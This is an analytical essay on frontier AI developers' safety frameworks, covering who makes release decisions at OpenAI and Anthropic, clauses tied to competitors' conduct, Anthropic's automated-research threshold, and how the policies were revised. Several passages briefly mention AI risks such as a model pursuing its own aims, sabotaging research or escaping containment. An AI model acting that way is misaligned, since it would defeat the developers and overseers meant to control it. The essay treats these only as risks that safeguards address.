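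When Astra reached the threshold, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing that it was Critical, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. These measures may well be adequate, but neither the 2023 framework nor its April 2025 successor had set a standard for Critical to compare them with.

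Google described five levels of security, from ordinary measures such as multi-factor authentication up to hardware that keeps the weights out of human reach, and four levels of protection for models in use. It did not say which levels even its lower thresholds would require, so a reader in May 2024 couldn't tell whether a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons would call for heavy spending or very little. At the highest level of protection in use, Google would be highly confident that nobody could reach the dangerous ability. It called the technical options for this level "an open research problem".

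The Effective Altruism Forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* objected that Google had made no advance commitments about safety practices, and that the document often used the word "aim" but never "commit". Google had presented the framework as exploratory and said that later versions would match safeguards to thresholds. The framework was candid as a research plan but required little of Google, more because it didn't specify what Google would do when a model reached a threshold than because the thresholds were distant.

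Meta was more definite about stopping. It would not release a High model, and it would stop developing a Critical one if it could not reduce the risk. It gave only examples of the safeguards that might allow a release, including filters against misuse and a staged launch. It also withheld the detailed steps of its attack scenarios while it considered how to balance transparency with security. This may be sensible, since a full list would help attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from working out how close a model is to a threshold.

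A company with a vague framework may still be doing serious safety work. Anthropic decided to implement the ASL-3 standard after concluding that its most recent model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need it. By the time it released Claude Opus 4, it was using more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Readers of the 2023 policy could not have predicted how much of this Anthropic would build or when it would start. Google and OpenAI may have had equally substantial plans that they didn't publish. The texts also don't show whether a company chose a threshold because it would cost little or because it marked a dangerous level of capability.

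## Clauses that leave room for discretion or depend on competitors

If a framework doesn't specify safeguards in advance, someone has to decide, when a finished model is ready for release, whether it has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI and Anthropic, that decision falls largely to the chief executive. Both companies have also made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. Either kind of clause can save a developer money by letting it release a model sooner without breaking its commitments.

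### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff test a model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. OpenAI sets pass marks for the tests beforehand, but the results only inform the group's finding, which also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the group finds that the model has reached a threshold, it considers whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

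The group can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms. It can act without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Only the board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, including a decision to release a model that an adviser considers dangerous.

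OpenAI doesn't attach a number to "sufficiently minimize". For each launch, it chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what result the safeguard must reach. It gives examples of possible safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, monitoring how people use it and verifying customers' identities, but says the list isn't definitive. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the standard "super vague". The critic thought the suggested measures against misuse were reasonable but couldn't tell how much assurance would be enough.

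OpenAI's framework allows it to reach opposite decisions from the same test results. Suppose expert testers attack a model for a month and get dangerous help from it twice. OpenAI could call the safeguards sufficient because two successes in a month are few and its monitoring would probably catch a real attacker, or insufficient because one success might lead to a catastrophe.

Some critics conclude that OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee any mitigation, and judging by its wording, they are nearly right. A model with High capability must have adequate safeguards before release, but OpenAI decides both whether the model has High capability and whether the safeguards are adequate. To break the rule openly, the chief executive would have to agree that the model was dangerous and its safeguards inadequate, and release it anyway. Even then, OpenAI could cite the power to accept remaining risks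 as a defence.

Security is a partial exception, because OpenAI lists practices it will require for High models, including multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock on-call staff and regular independent audits. An auditor could check whether these practices exist, but the critic thought they were too general for anyone to judge how secure the models would be.

Some clauses are also ambiguous about when a safeguard is required. For models with High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing harmful aims of its own) before large-scale use inside the company. But its explanation of the risk refers to models that also have "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. It's unclear whether every High cybersecurity model needs these safeguards or only those with both abilities. This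 question came up in the 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The narrower reading would cost OpenAI less because fewer models would need the safeguards.

A developer can change who does the assessments without changing its framework. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July 2026 and divided its work on biological and cyber risks among other teams, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Russian-language article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). OpenAI's framework assigns formal duties to the advisory group, Leadership and a board committee, so the reorganisation apparently didn't require revising it. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

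### Who decides at Anthropic and elsewhere

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes what the models can do, how Anthropic protects them, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on what to develop and release. The officer also makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decisions afterwards.

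Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic doesn't specify who determines whether the argument played a major role. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent approval requirement.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
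|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff |
| Who makes the final decision | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board can do | Review and reverse decisions | Approve or reject reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, together with the Trust |
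| When outsiders must take part | Only if OpenAI considers outside testing warranted and it is available | When a report on "highly capable" models has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for a review |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. This matters most in the hardest cases, where the Trust's approval is supposed to be a safeguard.

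Google DeepMind and Meta left room for judgement elsewhere. Google could choose the safeguards for each threshold case by case. Meta had to judge whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and if it decided the model would not, it did not need to consider whether the safeguards for a Critical model were adequate.

Developers have good reasons to leave some room for discretion. In its list of past revisions, Anthropic explains that fixed tests may miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. It now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. Discretion can also make a developer more careful. Anthropic's first use of ASL-3 and OpenAI's first High ratings were precautionary, and a rule that applied only to proven dangers would not have required them.

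However, this flexibility means outsiders have to rely on the people making the decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argued that a policy built on flexible arguments, which the company can revise at any time, rests mainly on trust. He called the policy a plan of action and wrote that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". That goes a little too far, since Anthropic does commit to publishing reports and to certain procedures, but it is much closer to the truth about how much risk Anthropic may accept.

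### How Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic used this discretion on a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, AI meets the threshold if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI doubles the pace of progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, which makes ninefold progress. Doubling the pace would mean making two such years' progress in one, or 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration. To judge this, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

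In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had seen a private version of the company's report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress in a year instead of 81-fold, and the difference is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

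METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't make the decision. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review, although METR could disclose any removals.

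On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had released a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

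Declaring a threshold met before there is proof is the cautious choice, because waiting could mean acting too late. But Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind or when it expected them, and it had withheld some of its forecasts from the public. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the November determination any better than the opposite one in August.

Most of Anthropic's competitor clauses apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold.

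### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

OpenAI's competitor clause starts from a duty and allows an exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require less of itself in the same area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
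- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework also requires OpenAI to share information to support its claim of being more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That fairly describes how far the clause might reach, but it leaves out most of the conditions.

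Suppose protection could be scored from 0 to 100. OpenAI's safeguards score 80, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards score 30. The conditions would then let OpenAI consider any score above 30, even if every other developer kept its safeguards at 80.

The requirement not to raise overall risk might still rule out most of that range. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself and doesn't define a "meaningful" increase. If attackers can already use the rival's model, OpenAI might conclude that weakening the safeguards on its own model would add little risk. It might also conclude the opposite, since a popular service could reach many people who would never have found the rival's model.

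Rivals can also affect the decision outside this procedure. When OpenAI's advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI asks them to consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". They review other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of how those companies protect them. OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions to this step, so the advisers could accept safeguards partly because a rival's were worse, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it may summarise or redact them.

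Because of the word "uniquely," Meta's model may stay below the Critical threshold if a rival's model is equally dangerous. In that case, Meta would not need to lower any safeguards or announce an exception.

### Appendix A, worked through a case

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has enough evidence about its competitors.

Suppose Anthropic, Firm B and Firm C will all soon finish highly capable models. Firm B can argue convincingly that its model won't cause a catastrophe, but Firm C can't. Anthropic's safeguards aren't ready. The table applies the three scenarios in Appendix A to this case.

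| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Does not apply, because the three firms are level |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk | Does not apply, because of Firm C |
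| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | May apply because of Firm B, but requires no delay |

Appendix A therefore doesn't require Anthropic to wait, although its safeguards aren't ready and one of its two rivals, Firm B, is doing better. If Firm C improved its safeguards enough, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched both firms. If Firm C instead fell so far behind that it would not have a highly capable model soon, Anthropic would have to delay until it matched Firm B. Anthropic's duty to delay can thus appear or disappear because of changes at Firm C, even if the danger from Anthropic's own model stays the same.

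Missing information also counts against a delay. If Firm C keeps its safeguards secret, Anthropic won't have strong evidence that they are good, even if they are. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a scenario applies. OpenAI's clause is stricter on this point, because OpenAI must keep its usual safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival has done worse.

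The word "every" makes the condition harder to meet as more companies enter the field. If each rival independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 64% with two rivals and 33% with five. Anthropic's leaders would also need strong evidence about each rival, possibly including companies in countries whose governments they distrust.

In the scenario where Anthropic leads, its promise ends when it loses the lead, which limits the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose the long halt in the earlier numerical example, which cost $2bn, would take ten months, but rivals would catch up after three. If the cost builds up evenly, the halt would cost $0.6bn, and the expected cost of an unbreakable promise at signing would fall from $0.44bn to $0.16bn. A developer that was level with its rivals from the start would not have to delay under this scenario.

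Under Appendix A, Anthropic is free of the duty that comes with a lead if it lacks clear evidence that competitors are not about to catch up, even if none of them has released a comparable or better model. News coverage has sometimes made this condition sound stricter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

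Appendix A leaves Anthropic free to pause voluntarily, and Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even in cases that the scenarios don't cover. It also has plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. These include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against biological and chemical misuse. For automated research, they include ambitious security projects and a system for logging and analysing all critical AI development work inside the company.

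"Strongly consider" is weak wording, because an outsider could hardly show that Anthropic had failed to consider something. But in late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the quality of its alignment work. It also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

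The sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could verify the new one. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough for the company to resume. Even so, I think the delay is evidence that Anthropic would slow down in situations Appendix A doesn't list. It isn't evidence that Anthropic would accept a much longer halt while rivals overtook it.

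### Whether anyone has used a competitor clause

No developer is publicly known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. If OpenAI invoked its clause, it would have to acknowledge publicly that it was lowering its requirements. If Anthropic relied partly on marginal risk because it judged industry-wide danger to be high, it would have to explain in a Risk Report how comparisons with rivals had affected its decision. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low, so it had little need to rely on marginal risk in that area.

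However, formal invocations would be a poor measure of how much rivals matter. OpenAI's advisers can take other companies' models into account as part of the baseline. When a competitor has weak safeguards, Anthropic's duty to delay never arises, so it doesn't have to invoke anything. A developer could benefit from either arrangement for years without an event that outsiders could count.

Appendix A may give outsiders a better test now that Anthropic has declared the research threshold met. If Anthropic concludes that a particular model is highly capable, or that it will soon have such a model, it will need to judge how close its competitors are and how well they protect their models. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in its November filing that it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies and would report further. Those reports could show which scenario it thinks applies,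 if any.

### Whether a lone pause would make anyone safer

Anthropic defends these clauses as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace, and the careful developer would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. When Anthropic gave this reasoning for removing its earlier pause commitment, it wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

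An example with invented numbers shows when withdrawing a model would increase total misuse risk. Anthropic, Firm B and Firm C each have 10 million users. Anthropic's new model and Firm B's model each create one unit of risk per million users, and Firm C's creates four, so the total is 60 units. If Anthropic withdraws its new model and its users stay with a harmless older one, the total falls to 50. But each million users who move to Firm C add four units, so the withdrawal increases total risk if more than 2.5 million of them switch.

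Probably few users would switch during a delay of several weeks, and many more would during a halt of several years. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short delay to finish safeguards. But Appendix A does not require even a short delay when a careless rival is as advanced as Anthropic.

The argument also works less well for accidents during development. Suppose each of the three developers has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance of at least one failure is about 5.9%. If one developer stops, the figure falls to about 4%, regardless of how many users switch. The pause would increase the risk only if it made the remaining developers considerably less careful, or if the paused developer would have produced safety research that protected the others.

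Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He believes that a successful company can improve the whole industry by showing that careful practices are possible. When researchers join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that rivals then become much more interested in the practice. He says being in the lead strengthens this effect, but acknowledges that it also accelerates the field.

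This could explain why developers copied one another's frameworks, and it may have raised standards that require little sacrifice. It is a less convincing reason to expect restraint from a company that would lose its lead by holding back. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but it would make that judgement while it had a great deal to lose by stopping.

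Critics reply that each developer can use the others' lack of restraint to excuse its own. Mowshowitz summarised the 2026 change as dropping a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". Tech Trenches made a similar objection to Anthropic's June 2026 pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. The June pledge was separate from Appendix A, but the appendix's requirement for strong evidence about every relevant competitor has the same weakness.

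Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called Anthropic the company most to blame for taking risks with AI that can build itself. In the statement, which the institute published on 18 November 2026, he claimed that Anthropic's leaders warn publicly about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that such AI is their competitive advantage. He is criticizing racing in general, and his statement doesn't show that a clause in the framework caused the race.

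Tegmark's claim about what Anthropic tells investors has some support in the company's prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that automating AI development is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company in that position has a strong reason to judge that its competitors are close behind and that their safeguards are doubtful. Under Appendix A, both judgements would release it from a duty to delay.

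The defence and the criticism are partly compatible. A conditional promise can help developers that would each wait if the others did, but only if each can check that the others are keeping it. Anthropic's clauses provide no way to obtain the evidence they require, so the clauses alone are unlikely to get developers to coordinate.

Amodei wants companies to admit independent evaluators with access similar to employees', and he has called for legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. These proposals are consistent with the defence that a lone pause fails because rivals continue. If that is true, a developer that wants a pause should support rules that bind all developers.

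But a company can also support regulation that suits it. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that a bill the company had drafted would override significant parts of state law. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin also thought the bill would make it very hard for the federal government to block the development or release of dangerous systems. Amodei replied with examples of costly choices Anthropic had made, including support for an earlier California safety law.

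### What scores for the wording can measure

Researchers have tried to judge the frameworks more systematically by scoring their texts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparison mentioned earlier, is the most detailed attempt and uses 65 criteria. The typical framework scored about 18%, while one that copied every leading practice would score 54%.

The gap between those figures matters more than either score alone. At least one company had already adopted each of the leading practices, so each was feasible, unlike some standards that critics set.

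This method is a limited guide to cost because each percentage depends on which criteria the scorers choose and how they weight them. Two frameworks could receive the same total even if one has detailed tests that the chief executive can ignore and the other has vague tests but a firm rule for stopping. The firm rule would probably cost far more for a developer with a dangerous model ready to release. Scorers also have to interpret phrases such as "sufficiently minimize", and someone who trusts the company may read them more generously.

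Scores for a framework's wording don't measure conduct, since a developer can do more than a low-scoring text promises or interpret a high-scoring one loosely. To connect the scores with cost, researchers would need to compare what each text required on a particular date with what the company did and what it would have done without the text. The scoring studies cover only what the texts required.

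## What the revisions changed, when and how openly

A strict promise puts little burden on a developer that can rewrite it before it falls due. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023, most recently with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would rewrite it again. Google DeepMind has also published new versions of its framework.

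A revision weakens a framework if it lets the developer do something the old text ruled out or skip something it required. Openness also matters, because a company faces few consequences for breaking a promise that it can loosen without anyone noticing.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

In Version 2.0, of October 2024, Anthropic made the ability to self-replicate a "checkpoint" instead of a threshold for ASL-3. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but it would no longer apply ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now thought abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

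The saving was probably limited. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its most capable model in May 2025 because of biological risks, so the change could have delayed those safeguards for its best models by at most seven months.

Version 2.0 loosened other rules. Anthropic had promised comprehensive tests at least every three months, and it now allowed six months between them. It dropped the sixfold safety margin and the rule about extra training that costs 1% as much as the original training. It also replaced lists of specific safeguards with descriptions of what they had to achieve. It still required expert testing of ASL-3 models for general release, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use and for trusted customers.

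Anthropic also took on new duties. It added a threshold for AI that can speed up AI research, and it promised written reports on capabilities and safeguards. It would now have to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold, whereas before, the model only had to pass tests chosen in advance.

On the day it published Version 2.0, Anthropic disclosed four lapses under the old version. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, though on one reading the policy required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times. In one domain, the tests had not been designed around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which seems fair. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps.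 In the other three cases, it extended the deadline, clarified the rule or dropped it.

Anthropic's list of notable changes left out a change to the escape clause covering careless competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From Version 2.0, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

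Anthropic put this wider clause in a footnote. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post comparing the two versions at the time, drew attention to it. The post also noted that Version 1.0 had aimed at "containment", which includes stopping a model from escaping by itself, while Version 2.0 covered only security against theft.

### Two revisions in the spring of 2025

In Version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and write its warning tests before training models past the ASL-3 trigger. It dropped that promise in Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) and said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. It argued that dangerous abilities don't develop in distinct levels, so tying each level to the next added needless complexity.

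Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, 52 days later. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the same day that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and later added that the current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the warning tests were still missing.

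Both were partly right. Version 2.1 had introduced a threshold for a model that could raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. It also set a threshold for AI progress so fast that effective compute would grow about a thousandfold in a year, compared with an average of 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic had described the next dangers in some detail, but it had dropped its deadline for writing the tests in advance, which would have fallen before the release of Opus 4.

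Anthropic did so "quietly" only in the sense that it disclosed the change where few people would find it. A copy of Version 2.1 saved on 2 April 2025, two days after it took effect, already has a changelog on the last of its 18 pages, where Anthropic states that it has "decided not to maintain" the commitment. In its summary on the policy's web page, Anthropic described the revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the promise it replaced. Obsolete later amended its article to note that the change was discussed in a marked-up PDF linked from the page.

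The next revision, version 2.2, came on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders acting on their own and all state-compromised ones. Critics read the policy's definitions to mean that a sophisticated insider was anyone with access to the systems that process a model's weights, which might include much of the technical staff.

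Anthropic reasoned that model theft was not the main danger at this level. Amateurs would more likely get help with a biological weapon through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any question, than from stolen weights. At the matching threshold for AI research, the concern was sabotage by the model itself, which requires no theft. Anthropic also thought the few employees who could steal a model hardly affected the risk.

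Critics replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread. They added that outside hackers often take over an employee's access, so a company that can't stop its own employees from stealing a model may not stop criminals either. One critic suspected that Anthropic changed the rule because it could not meet it, but acknowledged that the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

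Missing the standard could have been expensive. Under Version 2.1, Anthropic could use interim measures only if they gave the same level of assurance. Otherwise, it had to delete the model's weights and pause the training of any model at least as capable. Nothing public shows how close Anthropic came to having to do this.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry, and it moved most of the demanding safeguards into the second group.

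As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start from a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from a lower level and will add stronger safeguards if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Appendix A of the policy sets out these conditions. If Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, it can therefore stay at the lower level, whereas before it would have kept the stronger safeguards.

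Security against state hackers is the clearest case. The research organisation RAND ranks the protection of model weights on five levels, the fourth of which would protect against theft by state-level attackers. The old policy had reserved a similar standard for ASL-4, but Version 3.0 only recommends it for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic also merged two thresholds for automated AI research. Under the old policy, a model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to produce an "affirmative case" explaining what might go wrong if the model pursued its own aims and how the company had reduced that risk. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later,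 Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the requirement to produce an affirmative case when a model crossed it.

Anthropic appears to have dropped the rule just before it applied, but this may have saved little work, because the company was already doing much of it. It had promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day.

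Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had put models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer make a strong case that biological risks were low but couldn't show that they were high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to resolve this, but those results were ambiguous too, partly because stronger models had appeared before the trial finished. Uncertain findings made a weak case for action by other companies, and the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards required at the later levels might also be impossible for one company alone, and RAND describes its fifth security level as "currently not possible".

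Anthropic had met ASL-3 at what it called reasonable cost, but expected that ASL-4 and ASL-5 might cost far more to meet. It considered defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Instead, it restructured the policy and changed what it had promised before it reached them. Anthropic gave these reasons itself, so readers don't have to infer its motive from the date of the revision.

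### What Anthropic added in exchange

The main additions are Risk Reports, which cover dangers across all Anthropic's public models and some internal ones, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says that the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had reported meeting two goals: launching several research projects on unusually strong security and writing an internal report on data retention. Both are easier to achieve than the security itself.

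External review is compulsory mainly for heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold for automated research. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. Anthropic went beyond this minimum by letting METR review its August 2026 report before concluding that any model met that threshold.

Williams and Freund value these additions, particularly because no other developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with internal models. But Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so they describe the company as "grading its own homework". They suggest Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals, or required board approval before releasing models above a certain level, neither of which would have depended on what competitors did.

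Anthropic dropped or weakened a few other duties with less publicity. Under Version 2.1, it would notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, run exercises to prepare for events such as a pause in training, and tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of a decision to proceed before acting on it. Version 3.4 drops the first two, and the chief executive now normally informs the board and the Trust promptly after approving a report. Anthropic didn't mention these changes in its post on the rewrite or itemise them in its changelog. It may cover some of these duties in the separate documents it now keeps for legal compliance. Staff gained better channels for reporting breaches of the policy, with more than one person to report to and quarterly updates to the board.

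### Four revisions in under four months

Readers of Version 3.0 soon found unclear passages, and Anthropic revised the policy in April, May and July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewer. In Version 3.3, Anthropic redefined the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons around expertise that only a few hundred specialists have.

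The threshold for automated research caused the most difficulty. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either that AI as a whole advanced twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in Version 3.1. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

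Version 3.4 also dealt with the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress used to be ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been, since threefold yearly progress takes two years to reach ninefold. This doesn't meet the threshold under Version 3.4, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, which here means 81-fold a year. Anthropic explains that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend could simply continue.

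That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose. It also means that AI could already be doing much of the research at Anthropic without triggering the duties attached to the threshold.

Whether a revision makes a framework more or less open also depends on the version it is compared with. Under Version 3.4, Anthropic shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. That is less open than Version 3.0 from February 2026, which promised them to all staff with regular clearance, but more open than Version 2.1 from 2025, which gave those staff only summaries of the equivalent reports.

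### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced most of its changes when it replaced its framework in April 2025. It removed persuasion, one of the four kinds of risk it had tracked since 2023, and said it would address that risk through other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. After that, the framework no longer required a halt at any level of persuasive ability.

It also abolished the Low and Medium levels. This had little effect on the safeguards required before release, because a model rated Medium had never needed extra ones. But outsiders lost a published rating that could have shown a model moving towards High.

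Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI had left one change off its list. In 2023, the company had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned, or given extra training, for a particular kind of misuse. Without such tests, a model can look safer than it would be if someone retrained it. Adler read the new framework as requiring them only for models whose weights OpenAI planned to release. He accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but wanted the company to be open about dropping them.

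OpenAI was still using the 2025 wording of its framework when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026. Nobody can tell whether the next revision will be stricter or looser until there is a text to compare.

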